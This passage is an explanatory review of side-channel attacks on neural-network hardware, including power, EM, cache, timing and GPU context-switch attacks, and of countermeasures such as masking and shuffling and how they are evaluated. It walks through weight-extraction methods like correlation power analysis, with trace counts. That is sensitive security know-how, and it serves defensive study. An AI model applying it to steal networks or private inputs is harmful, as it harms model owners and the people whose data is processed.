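# Side-Channel Countermeasures for Deep Learning: What They Protect and What They Cost

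## What does a running neural network leak, and how can the leak be reduced?

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information about the data or program behind it. For example, a chip draws a little more current when more of its transistors switch, and how many switch depends on the numbers it is processing. Cryptographers published the first attacks of this kind in the 1990s, mainly to recover secret keys from smart cards and similar small devices. Since 2018, researchers have used the same methods against neural networks (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*). Engineers have developed countermeasures, which are changes to the chip, software or network that make the side channel less useful to an attacker. Each countermeasure reduces only some leaks, and each either requires more chip area, energy,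 time or memory, or lowers the network's accuracy.

A neural network computes its answer in layers, and each layer consists of many small units, or neurons. A neuron takes the outputs x of the previous layer, multiplies each by a learned number, its weight w, and adds up the products together with a constant b, the bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

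A common choice for f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The chip builds the sum step by step, multiplying one input by one weight and adding the product to a running total. This step, called the multiply-accumulate operation, takes up most of a network's running time. *Double Strike* (2026) explains that the chip's power consumption during this step depends statistically on the inputs and the intermediate results. In networks for images, many layers are convolutional. A small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the picture, so the chip multiplies the same few weights by many different inputs. Training sets the weights, and inference applies the trained network to new data. Most side-channel attacks on networks target inference.

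### The three secrets

An attacker may be after the architecture, the weights or the inputs.

A network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. Companies often modify a published design and keep the result secret. The architecture has some value to a competitor on its own, but it matters more as a step towards recovering the weights. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the physical attacks published up to then and found that every attack on weights either assumed a known architecture or recovered it first.

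The owner paid for the training data, computing time and expertise that produced the weights. Someone who has the architecture and the weights has a working copy of the network and can sell the same service without those costs. An attacker can also use the copy to privately prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make the network give a wrong answer.

The inputs usually belong to someone other than the network's owner, such as a patient whose scan goes through a diagnostic network or a passer-by in front of a camera. An attacker can do harm without recovering the whole input. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, point out that the class the network assigns to an input can itself be health information. The attacks on inputs that they reviewed worked on fairly simple images, such as handwritten digits or medical images with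 a plain background. A countermeasure that protects the owner's weights may do nothing to protect the inputs.

### Five attack classes

**Power.** A circuit's power use varies with the data mostly because of switching. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) gives the standard formula for the power a circuit uses when it changes state, P = αCV²f, where C is the electrical load, V the supply voltage, f the switching frequency and α the fraction of the time the transistors are switching, which depends on the data. Attackers rarely model the whole circuit. Instead, they estimate power by counting the ones in a binary number (its Hamming weight) or the bits that change when one number replaces another (the Hamming distance). With a single recording, or trace, an attacker can often pick out layers by eye, because convolutions produce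 long repetitive patterns. Recovering weights takes many traces and statistical analysis. Attackers usually measure power with a probe on the supply line and an oscilloscope, but on some processors software can also read power use through interfaces such as Intel's RAPL.

**Electromagnetic (EM).** The same currents create fields that an antenna can pick up. Unlike a measurement of total power, a small probe can measure one part of a chip, and the attacker does not have to cut into the supply circuit. The probe normally sits within millimetres of the chip or its surrounding components. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) detected weight-related emissions from an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, from 100 cm away and through glass. Their test favoured the attacker, who already knew the seven preceding weights and had 2 million traces. The correct value ranked first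 among 5,106 candidates for one test weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. They do not yet consider the distant attack practical.

A **cache** is a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data close to the processor, and programs on the same machine often share it. In a Flush+Reload attack, the attacker's program removes a piece of shared memory, such as a routine in a mathematics library, from the cache and later measures how quickly it loads again. A fast load means the victim's program used the routine in between. Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later checks which pieces the victim's program has pushed out. Both attacks require running a program on the victim's machine, but not physical access to it. The Cache Telepathy attack used these methods to infer layer sizes. An attacker who can watch the traffic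 between a chip and its external memory can learn similar things from the addresses alone.

**Timing.** How long a run takes depends on the network's layers and sometimes on the data. For example, some software skips multiplications by zero, so its run time varies with the input. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack that used this effect to predict the network's classification. Timing attacks can require less access than other classes of attack. Anyone who can submit an input and time the reply can roughly measure the run time, so a network connection may be enough, although connection delays make the measurement less precise. Chips designed for neural networks leak less through timing. According to Lee and colleagues, they generally finish each operation in a fixed number of clock cycles, which leaves coarse information such as the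 time per layer.

**Context switching.** Cloud customers can share a graphics processor (GPU) by taking turns. At each turn, the GPU saves one program's state and loads another's, and the delays depend on what the other program was doing. The attacker needs to run code on the victim's GPU, which a public cloud customer can do if the two share it at the right time. The Leaky DNN attack used these delays to work out the types and order of a network's layers.

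Attacks of the same class can require different kinds of access. Méndez Real and Salvador distinguish software-only attacks, physical attacks and a category they call remote, in which software takes a physical measurement. Power attacks are the clearest example, because an attacker can measure power either with a physical probe or remotely. Several customers may share an FPGA, a chip whose circuits each user can configure, and one of them can build a small circuit that senses another's power use. Locking the server room prevents attacks with a probe but not attacks from another customer on the same chip.

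### BarraCUDA: weights from a GPU's emissions

In *BarraCUDA*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and cameras. Their attack assumes that the attacker has physical access to the device, knows the network's architecture and can see its inputs. The researchers got the cleanest signal by placing a probe between two capacitors beside the chip.

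Most of the preparation concerned the software. NVIDIA's inference program, TensorRT, is closed source, so the team disassembled it to learn the order in which it adds up the products. They then ran networks with weights they chose and used a statistical leakage test to find where in the trace each running total appears.

After that the attack proceeds one weight at a time. If s is the running total, the device computes

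sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

The attacker knows the input xⱼ and, from earlier steps, the previous total sⱼ₋₁, so only the weight wⱼ is unknown. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 can take about 35,000 values. For each candidate, the attacker calculates what sⱼ would have been in every recorded run, converts it into a Hamming weight or Hamming distance, and checks how strongly these predictions correlate with the measured signal across all traces. The attacker takes the candidate with the highest correlation as the recovered weight and moves on to the next weight. This method is called correlation power analysis, and it works the same way on EM traces.

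The 2023 experiment used 15 million traces, collected and processed over 10 days, to attack only two convolutional layers, each with one kernel of five weights. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) extended the attack to real-world convolutional networks in a version published at the USENIX Security conference. On the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters, using at most 20 million traces. They lacked the computing resources to extract the whole network, but they believed a well-funded company or state would have enough. NVIDIA rated the problem as low severity and advised users to prevent physical access.

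These results warrant caution for two reasons. The weights in the EfficientNet experiment were random, not trained. The team also expected that deeper layers would need no more traces than shallow ones, but in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated the attack on complete, trained networks and found that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth. Three members of the BarraCUDA team, including Peter Horvath, co-wrote that paper.

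The attack has since improved. GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, and threads in a group often multiply the same weights by different inputs. *Kraken*, by Horvath and colleagues, predicted the combined signal of such a group instead of that of a single thread. On a Jetson Orin Nano, the successor device, it needed about 100,000 traces per weight on average. The fairer comparison is probably with BarraCUDA's results for 8-bit weights on the same device, which averaged 300,000 traces, rather than with the millions that *Kraken* cites from BarraCUDA. By that comparison, *Kraken* needed about a third as many traces, and it attacked faster and more parallel circuits.

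### Why a network is not like a cryptographic key

Most countermeasures for neural networks come from cryptography, but the two targets differ. A cryptographic key has 128 or 256 bits, while even the small image classifier that Qaiss and colleagues used as their main target has about 550,000 weights. Ciphers are also public standards, whereas each network has its own architecture and number format, and the attacker has to learn both before starting the correlation analysis.

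The largest difference between stealing a key and stealing a network is that a key with one wrong bit is useless, while a network with slightly wrong weights usually still works. Qaiss and colleagues simulated both attacks without noise, so the attacker saw exact Hamming weights or distances. Recovering a key for AES, the standard cipher, took fewer than ten traces. For the small eight-layer classifier, 150,000 traces did not recover every weight exactly, but 5,000 were enough to make a copy as accurate as the original.

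Rounding explains much of the difficulty. The networks in this simulation used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about three decimal digits. Once the running total is large, adding the next product changes only its last digits or nothing at all, so two neighbouring candidates for the weight give the same total and measuring it can't distinguish them. Deeper layers are also harder to copy because a classifier discards detail as it goes. The values that reach later layers therefore vary less, and correlation analysis depends on variation. Copying VGG-11, an 11-layer network, to its original accuracy took 20,000 traces, but 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers. With realistic noise, a network's first layer alone required more than ten million traces.

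An attacker may need fewer traces than these figures suggest, so they are not a safety margin. The simulation used only one position of each kernel per trace for any given weight, while *Kraken* showed that an attacker can reduce the number of traces needed by combining several uses of the same weight. Recovering only some of the layers is also useful to an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered, retrained the rest, and needed much less training data to match the target. Countermeasures are therefore harder to judge than in cryptography, since a defence that prevents exact recovery may still leave the attacker with a good copy.

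Regular, parallel computation can make an attack harder or easier. Lee and colleagues regard parallelism as an obstacle to the attacker because it mixes many multiplications together in the recording. This is true when the attacker does not know the schedule, but when the attacker does, as in *Kraken*, parallel threads that share a weight strengthen the signal. The fixed schedule of a dedicated chip removes fine timing differences, but it also gives memory traffic a regular pattern that makes the boundaries between layers easy to see.

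### Families of countermeasure

The attacks reviewed in *SoK* all target devices without countermeasures. Defences against them fall into six families, and many designs combine more than one.

- **Masking** splits each secret value into random shares, so that no single share reveals it. The device computes on the shares and recombines them at the end.
- **Hiding** makes the leak weaker, noisier or harder to align, but does not remove its dependence on the secret. Examples are noise generators, metal shields, circuits that switch the same number of bits whatever the data, and shuffling, which runs independent operations in a new random order at each inference.
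- **Isolation** stops the attacker's program from sharing hardware with the victim, for instance by reserving part of a cache for one program.
- **Constant behaviour** means that the program takes the same time and the same path, and touches the same memory, whatever the secret values are.
- **Decoys** are extra operations or memory accesses that serve no purpose in the computation and mislead anyone who observes it.
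- **Detection** leaves the leak in place and looks for signs of an attack, such as an unusual number of cache misses, so that the system can raise an alarm or stop the suspicious program. Mohammadi and colleagues note that most of this work has dealt with ciphers and not with neural networks.

Defences also differ in where they are implemented. Engineers can build a defence into the chip, where it can protect every network that runs there but usually cannot be added to devices already sold. They can add it in software, which can reach existing devices through an update but creates extra work for a processor that was not designed for it. Or they can change the network itself during training, for example so that it tolerates some variation in how the device later computes it. Masking can be implemented as a circuit or as a program, so knowing which family a defence belongs to is not enough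 to predict what kind of overhead it adds.

BarraCUDA suggests a software defence in which a convolution starts its running total at the bias instead of the usual zero. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the search from 16 bits to 32. This works for 16-bit floating-point networks, but it can't be used in the 8-bit version of the same software, where the bias has a different number format from the running total.

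## How are protection and overhead measured?

Researchers usually measure protection against power and EM attacks in traces. Some attack the protected device and count the traces they need to recover a secret. Others run a statistical test that looks for a leak without exploiting it. A design can do well by one method and badly by the other, so readers need to know which method produced a figure. There is no common unit for protection against the other classes of attack, and overhead is measured in several different units.

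### Correlation power analysis on one weight

BarraCUDA uses correlation power analysis, in which the attacker predicts the signal for every candidate weight, for example by counting the 1 bits in the running total. The attacker then picks the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the traces, usually measured by Pearson's correlation coefficient, ρ. This coefficient is 1 when the measurements rise and fall exactly in line with the predictions and 0 when the two have no linear relationship.

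Suppose that the running total starts at zero, the true weight is 3 and the attacker sends the inputs 1, 2, 5 and 7. The totals are 3, 6, 15 and 21, which contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones in binary. Because of noise, the attacker measures 2.3, 1.8, 4.1 and 3.0 in some unit of power. Four of the candidates then compare as follows:

| Candidate weight | Predicted ones for inputs 1, 2, 5, 7 | Correlation with measurements |
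|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.98 |

With only four traces, a little more noise could put 5 ahead of 3. More traces would prevent that, but they could not separate 3 from 6. Doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing the number of ones, so the predictions for 3 and 6 are identical. Horváth and colleagues note that such ties make convolutions harder to attack, and that attackers can get better results by predicting how many bits change when the running total updates.

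The smallest number of traces needed to rank the correct candidate first directly measures protection, but only against the attack that the researchers tried. If their power model was poor or they failed to align the traces, the device looks safer than it is.

### The leakage test

Trying every known attack takes a lot of expertise, and new ones keep appearing. In *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015) instead proposed a standard statistical test for ciphers, which they had first presented at a US government workshop in 2011. The test became known as Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), and researchers now commonly apply it to neural networks.

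In the most common version, the tester records two groups of traces. The device processes the same fixed input every time in one group and a new random input every time in the other. The tester mixes the two kinds of run, so that a slow change such as rising temperature does not look like a leak. At each point in time, the tester then calculates

t = (mean_f − mean_r) / √(var_f/N_f + var_r/N_r)

Here mean is the average signal, var is its variance and N is the number of traces, while f and r mark the fixed and random groups. The fraction divides the difference between the two averages by the difference that chance alone would typically produce. A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence of a leak. Without a leak, the chance that any one point scores outside this range is less than 1 in 100,000. A smart card that ran AES without countermeasures reached 74.9, and Goodwill and colleagues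 needed only four minutes of recording to show that it failed the test.

The longer the trace, the more likely a leak-free device is to exceed the 4.5 threshold somewhere by chance. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Sound and Optimal Leakage Detection Procedure*, calculated that the probability is 6.6% for traces of 10,000 points and 99.9% for traces of a million points. They recommend a threshold that rises with the length of the trace, such as 5.73 for a million points if the tester accepts a 1% rate of false alarms. Goodwill and colleagues instead fail a device only if two independent experiments exceed the threshold at the same point and in the same direction. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, calculated that this keeps the false-alarm rate close to zero even for traces of millions of points.

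The t-score also depends on the number of traces, so it does not by itself measure the size of a leak. For a given leak, the score grows with the square root of the number of traces. Suppose a defence lowers the score from 300 to 100 in a test with 100,000 traces. An attacker or tester would then need nine times as many traces to detect the leak, but that is still only about 200. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *No TPU Left Behind*, measured a reduction of about this size in one layer of a small network on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running networks on small devices.

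When a neural network is tested, the two groups differ in their inputs but share the same weights, so a failed test shows that the signal depends on the input. This is a problem if the input is secret, but the leak may be harmless if the secret is the weights. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, saw scores above the threshold at the start of their masked design's trace and attributed them to the chip loading the pixels, before any weight was exposed. A tester has to know what the chip is computing at the time of such a leak to decide whether it matters.

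### What a passed test shows

A pass shows that the test detected no leak with this number of traces. It does not show that no attack works.

A small leak may simply need more traces. One of the masked variants that Dubey and colleagues built began to leak detectably at around 270,000 traces, so a test with 100,000 would probably have passed it. Whitnall and Oswald give a formula for the number of traces needed to find a leak of a given size:

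N = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

The leak's size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the signal. The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted rates of false alarms and missed leaks. With both rates at 5%, detecting a leak of d = 0.04 takes about 32,500 traces. With the 4.5 threshold and the same 5% rate of missed leaks, it takes about 94,000. The smallest leaks that let Whitnall and Oswald recover parts of the key when they attacked AES on two processors and an RFID chip were between 0.04 and 0.06. They also argue that testers should consider leaks of 0.001, because other researchers have attacked masked hardware with up to 500 million traces. Detecting a leak that small at the 5% rates takes almost 52 million traces.

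The ±4.5 threshold controls how often a leak-free point triggers a false alarm, so a pass doesn't establish how likely it is that a design is free of leaks. Researchers sometimes misread the statistic by attaching a confidence level to a pass. Dubey and colleagues, for example, write that scores within ±4.5 mean that the traces leak nothing, with up to 99.99% confidence.

The basic test also compares only averages at single points, so it checks only first-order security, which means that the average signal at every point is independent of the secret. An attacker may still find the secret by combining several points or analyzing the spread of the signal. Testers can look for these higher-order leaks by transforming the traces first, for example by multiplying pairs of points, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the trace length.

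The test can also miss leaks because it uses one fixed input, which may happen to produce an average signal close to that of random inputs. It covers only the side channel that the tester records, so a pass on power traces is no evidence about EM, where a small probe can pick up signals from one part of the chip. In the original demonstration, the only protected device was a masked AES circuit, on which the testers could not repeat the same operation with the same key and data. It therefore passed without taking the fixed-versus-random test, based on other tests that sort random-input traces by intermediate values.

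The standards bodies accept most of these limits. ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024) rates the assurance its tests can provide as low to medium. Its introduction acknowledges that attackers with more resources or more sophisticated techniques can still succeed against a device that has passed.

### How the number of traces grows

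Nobody can test with unlimited traces, so designers often use rules about how a countermeasure changes the number of traces an attacker needs to support their security claims. Three rules cover most cases, and each depends on assumptions about the attacker.

**No countermeasure: 1/ρ².** To judge whether a correlation is real, Ding and colleagues use the score

½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) × √N

where N is now the total number of traces. For small ρ, the logarithmic term is almost equal to ρ, so the score is about ρ√N. Setting this equal to a threshold c gives N ≈ (c/ρ)². With c = 4.5, a correlation of 0.1 takes about 2,000 traces and a correlation of 0.01 takes about 200,000. An attack needs more than this if a wrong candidate has almost the same correlation as the right one, but the number still rises as the square when noise shrinks all the correlations together.

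In the rule, noise affects the number of traces through ρ. When noise is much larger than the signal, ρ² is roughly the signal variance divided by the noise variance, so the number of traces is proportional to the noise variance.

**The protection from masking with d shares grows as the noise variance to the power d.** Consider a secret bit with two shares. The first share is a random bit. The second is a copy of the first if the secret is 0 and its opposite if the secret is 1. Each share is 0 half the time, whatever the secret is, so the average signal at the point where the chip handles either share reveals nothing about the secret. But an attacker can take the signals at both points, subtract the average from each and multiply the results. The product tends to be positive when the shares match (secret 0) and negative when they differ (secret 1).

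Multiplying the signals also multiplies the noise. If each point has noise variance σ², the product of two points has a noise variance of about σ⁴, so ρ² falls as 1/σ⁴ and the number of traces needed rises as σ⁴. With d shares, the attacker multiplies d points, and the number of traces needed rises as (σ²)ᵈ.

This rule assumes that the noise at the different points is independent and that the chip never combines the shares by accident. It also requires a noisy device, because masking is effective only with enough measurement noise (Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues, *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks*, 2012). On a quiet device, an attacker can almost read the individual shares from the trace, so another share adds little protection.

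**Shuffling n operations multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by n², or by n if the attacker sums over the n positions.** When a device runs the operations in random order, the targeted operation occupies any given position in only one trace out of n. In the other traces, an attacker who looks at that position correlates predictions with unrelated operations. The correlation therefore falls from ρ to ρ/n, and by the first rule the number of traces rises by a factor of n². Dubey and colleagues state the n² rule for shuffling the order of the neurons in a layer.

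However, an attacker who knows where the n positions are in the trace can add up the signal at all of them. The sum always includes the targeted operation, so none of the signal is lost, but it also includes the noise of all n positions. The noise variance and the number of traces needed therefore both rise by a factor of n. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues studied several variants of shuffling and concluded that earlier work had overstated the improvement in security.

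A hypothetical device can be broken with 200 traces. Shuffling over 100 positions raises this to 200 × 100² = 2 million traces if the attacker looks at one position, but only to 200 × 100 = 20,000 if the attacker sums over all of them. Doubling the noise variance instead would raise the 200 to about 400. If breaking a two-share version took 10,000 traces, doubling the noise variance would raise that to about 40,000.

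The gap between 20,000 and 2 million comes entirely from the choice of attack, so a figure derived from the n² rule is best treated as an upper estimate. Moradi, Mischke and Paar (2011), in *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware*, found that attacks on an FPGA took more traces with masking, shuffling and added noise, which supports the rules on the direction of the effect. But a rule can fail altogether if the trace reveals the random choices. *Double Strike* describes such a failure in a defence that randomly skips operations, whose designers had claimed that the number of traces needed would grow exponentially.

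### Why tests stop at a few million traces

Recording a neural network takes far longer than recording a cipher. Dubey and colleagues protected a small network that classifies handwritten digits using single-bit weights. One inference on their FPGA still takes about 3 million clock cycles, because the design uses a single adder to save area. At 24 MHz that is 122 milliseconds, and their oscilloscope recorded 15 million points in that time.

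Recording 2 million traces took a week, and the traces filled about 28 terabytes. Calculating one plot of t-scores then took three days on a high-end PC. The researchers estimate that, at the same rate, recording the 100 million traces of a thorough AES evaluation would take about a year. A faster oscilloscope interface would shorten the recording, but running 2 million inferences alone takes almost three days.

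Testers therefore take shortcuts. For their later variants, Dubey and colleagues recorded only short stretches of the inference, chosen to cover each kind of computation. They also tested one building block, a masked logic gate, separately. Its signal was so weak that 10 million traces revealed no leak, and the expected second-order leak appeared only when they ran 32 copies side by side. This kind of check is worth looking for in any evaluation, because a test set-up that cannot detect a known leak will also pass designs that leak. A simpler check is to switch off the random number generator that supplies the masks and confirm that the design then fails, as theirs did.

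Ideally, a side-channel defence for a cipher withstands so many traces that the attack is as hard as breaking the cipher mathematically, which is practically impossible. Dubey and colleagues argue that neural networks need less protection. An attacker who can query a small network a few million times can work out its weights from the answers alone, so the researchers see little use in a defence that withstands more traces than that. Their argument is reasonable for small networks whose outputs the attacker can see in detail, but weaker for devices that reveal little of their output and for larger networks, which may be much harder to copy through queries.

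The number of traces varies widely between evaluations. Kurian and colleagues used 100,000 traces for their main tests and 20,000 for the configuration with the lowest scores, while Dubey and colleagues used 2 million. By the square-root rule, the same leak would score ten times higher with 2 million traces than with 20,000.

### Measuring cache, timing and shared-GPU leaks

Attacks through caches, timing and context switching mostly target the architecture, and researchers describe their success in other terms.

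One measure of protection is the number of **candidate architectures** that remain after the attack. If each of a network's ten layers could have one of four kernel sizes, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. An attacker who learns the kernel size of eight layers is left with 16. This number depends on which candidates the attacker considered at the start. Many attacks surveyed by Horváth and colleagues pick from a list of known architectures or assume square kernels, and an attacker who makes the wrong assumption can end up with a single, incorrect candidate.

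**Classification accuracy** is how often the attacker correctly identifies a property of the network, such as the type of a layer. It should be compared with random guessing, which is right 50% of the time with two equally likely options but only 1% of the time with a hundred. It is easy to confuse with the accuracy of the stolen network, which measures how well the copy performs its task.

**Bits leaked** measure how much an attack reduces the attacker's uncertainty, on a logarithmic scale. In the example with ten layers, the attacker starts with 20 bits of uncertainty (2²⁰ combinations) and ends with 4 bits (2⁴), so the attack leaks 16 bits. This calculation assumes all candidates are equally likely. Real designers prefer some architectures to others, so the attacker's remaining uncertainty may be less than 4 bits.

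None of these measures converts into a number of traces. A trace count measures how much averaging it takes to find a fixed secret under random noise, and in a power attack more traces almost always help. In a cache attack, one clean run may reveal everything the cache can, and further runs add nothing if the remaining candidates use the cache in the same way. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 4 kernel and a 4 × 3 kernel, which both take up 650 positions and perform 7,800 multiplications on an image of 28 × 28 pixels. An attacker who learns only the number of multiplications cannot tell them apart, however often the network runs, although their EM traces did differ. To compare a cache defence with a power defence in one unit, researchers would need to measure how an attacker's success in finding the same secret grows with repeated observation under each defence.

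### Measuring what a defence costs

Hardware designers report **chip area**, usually in square millimetres or as the equivalent number of simple logic gates. FPGAs have a fixed stock of components, so designers count how many the circuit uses. A look-up table (LUT) is a small memory that can act as any logic function of a few inputs, and a flip-flop stores one bit between clock cycles. Dubey and colleagues give more weight to LUTs because each block of their FPGA has four LUTs and eight flip-flops, and the LUTs run out first.

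**Running time** is reported in clock cycles or in seconds per inference. Added circuits may force the chip to run at a lower clock frequency, so that each inference takes longer even though the number of cycles stays the same. **Energy per inference**, which matters most for battery-powered devices, is average power multiplied by running time. A defence that raises power by half and doubles the running time therefore triples the energy.

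Defences in software or training have their own kinds of overhead. **Memory** includes the stored network and any extra working space. The developer usually bears extra **training time** only once, while extra running time recurs with every inference on every device. Changes in **accuracy** are clearest in percentage points. A fall from 90% to 88% is a loss of 2 percentage points, although it means a fifth more errors.

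A designer can often save area by reusing one circuit many times, or save time by building many copies of it. The **area-delay product**, area multiplied by running time, combines the two in one figure. Dubey and colleagues define area as LUTs plus flip-flops and delay as the number of cycles, but they don't use this definition consistently within their article. They report an area-delay overhead of 4.7 times the baseline for their improved masked design, but this is the increase in LUTs alone. Under their own definition, the component counts and cycles they report give an overhead of about 5.7.

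The choice of baseline can matter far more than that. Dubey and colleagues compared their sequential design with an earlier parallel one, both unprotected, and found that the parallel design's area-delay product was 68 times better. A defence could multiply the parallel design's area-delay product by 20 and still leave it more than three times better than that of the unprotected sequential design.

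## What does masking cost, and what does it protect?

A masked device computes on random shares of each secret, and the overhead depends mostly on whether the type of share suits the operation. A neural network alternates between adding up products and checking signs, and the type of share that is most efficient for one is poorly suited to the other.

### Two ways to split a number

On a chip that works with 4-bit numbers, values run from 0 to 15 and then wrap around to 0. To split the secret number 6 into **arithmetic shares**, the chip draws a random number, say 9, and subtracts it from 6. The result, −3, wraps around to 13. The shares are 9 and 13, and their sum, 22, wraps around to 6. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, whatever the secret is.

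Addition with these shares takes little computation. Suppose the chip has also split the number 5 into 14 and 7. Without ever combining the two shares of the same secret, it adds the first shares (9 + 14 = 23, which wraps to 7) and the second shares (13 + 7 = 20, which wraps to 4). The results, 7 and 4, are shares of 11, the correct sum.

**Boolean shares** use the XOR operation, written ⊕, which gives a 1 wherever the bits of two binary numbers differ. With the same random number 9 (1001 in binary), the number 6 (0110) has the shares 1001 and 1111, and XORing them gives 0110 again.

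Boolean shares are better than arithmetic shares for checking a number's sign. Chips usually store negative numbers with a top bit of 1. In four bits, −3 is 1101. With the random number 0110, its Boolean shares are 0110 and 1011. Their top bits differ, so the number is negative. With the same random number, the arithmetic shares of −3 are 0110 and 0111. Both top bits are 0 even though the number is negative, because the sign also depends on a carry from the lower bits. To find that carry directly, the chip would have to add the shares, which would expose the secret.

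Addition, in turn, is expensive with Boolean shares. Each bit of a sum is the XOR of the two input bits and the incoming carry, which the chip can compute on each share separately. The outgoing carry also needs AND operations, and these mix the shares. If a = a₀ ⊕ a₁ and b = b₀ ⊕ b₁, then

a AND b = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

One AND has become four, and the chip has to combine their results without exposing a or b along the way.

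ReLU and argmax both require the sign of a value. Argmax, the last step of a classifier, finds the class with the highest score by subtracting scores from one another. A designer can use Boolean shares throughout, which makes every addition take more computation, or use arithmetic shares for the sums and convert them to Boolean shares for each ReLU. The conversion is itself a masked computation that uses extra random numbers.

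Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022), in *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, counted the operations for a software design that splits both inputs and weights and converts between the two types of share:

| Step | Without masking | With two shares |
|---|---|---|
| One product in a neuron's sum | 1 addition, 1 multiplication | 4 additions, 4 multiplications |
| ReLU | 1 multiplication, 1 comparison | 8 additions, 36 multiplications, 130 bitwise operations |
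| Finding the larger of two values | 1 addition, 2 multiplications, 1 comparison | 4 additions, 42 multiplications, 252 bitwise operations |

Masking ReLU therefore takes 174 operations instead of two. ReLU's share of the total depends on the layer. A neuron with 784 inputs needs more than 6,000 masked operations for its sum, so ReLU adds less than 3%. In a convolution with a 5 × 5 kernel and a single input channel, the sum takes only about 200 operations, so ReLU accounts for almost half of the total.

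### Glitches and fresh random bits

The chip can leak a secret input if it combines the four AND terms in the wrong order. If it starts with a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁, it computes a₀ AND b, which is always 0 when b is 0 but is 1 half of the time when b is 1, so the average signal reveals b. Trichina's AND gate avoids this by starting with a random bit r and combining the four terms with it one at a time, so that every intermediate result is random.

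Each gate needs a fresh random bit, r. If two gates used the same r and a later step XORed their outputs, the two copies of r would cancel out and remove the mask.

A masked circuit can also leak because its signals arrive at different times. If r arrives late, the gate briefly computes a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ without it and exposes b. This glitch lasts a fraction of a clock cycle, but it draws power that an attacker can measure. Designers can prevent it by placing flip-flops between the steps to hold each signal until the next clock cycle, so that all the signals arrive together. The masked AND gate then takes several cycles and needs storage for its intermediate bits.

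### MaskedNet and the sign bit

In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) presented what they describe as the first countermeasure against power attacks on neural networks. They protected a handwritten-digit classifier running on a Kintex-7 FPGA. The network has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and uses single-bit weights. For each of an image's 784 pixels, the chip splits the value a into two shares, a random number r and the difference a − r. A tree of adders sums one set of shares and then the other.

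Ciphers mostly use arithmetic that wraps around, but these adders in an ordinary neural network do not, so a subtraction can give a negative number. A pixel a and a random number r both range from 0 to 255. The share a − r is positive 75% of the time if the pixel is brighter than 128, but only 25% of the time if it is darker, so its sign leaks information about the pixel.

The team used hiding to protect the sign bit. They computed it with gates that produce each output together with its opposite and reset both to zero before every step, which keeps power use almost constant. This reduced the leak, but after about 40,000 traces, a statistical test could still tell positive shares from negative ones.

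The rest of the network required new circuits. Each neuron outputs only the sign of its sum, and a chain of 19 small look-up tables finds it by passing a masked carry from the lowest bit to the highest. The chain produces Boolean shares, which more tables convert back into arithmetic shares for the next layer. For argmax, the team rearranged the comparison. If two classes have the scores a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, the first is at least as high when

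(a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁) ≥ 0

Each bracket contains shares of two different scores, so the chip never combines both shares of one score. The chip can also reuse the circuit that finds signs.

An attack succeeded after about 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, but still failed after 100,000 with them switched on. A second-order attack, which uses the spread of the signal instead of its average, succeeded after about 3,700. Against this attacker, masking raised the number of traces needed by less than a factor of 20, and the chip can run 3,700 inferences in little more than a second. The test board had unusually little noise, and Dubey and colleagues expect attacks on real devices to need more traces. The number needed without masking also depends on the target. A separate attack on weights in the unmasked adder tree took about 45,000 traces.

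Masking increased the running time by a factor of 2.3, from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, mainly because the adders process the two sets of shares one after the other. The masked design needed 2.7 times as many LUTs and 1.8 times as many flip-flops as the unmasked one. The paper's abstract appears to swap the time and area factors.

### BoMaNet: Boolean shares throughout

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) avoided the sign-bit leak by using only Boolean shares. It broke the whole computation into XOR and AND operations and replaced every AND with a version of Trichina's gate that has flip-flops between its steps. The network was similar to MaskedNet's, with 1,010 neurons in each hidden layer, but the hardware design used a smaller Spartan-6 FPGA and a single adder instead of a tree of adders.

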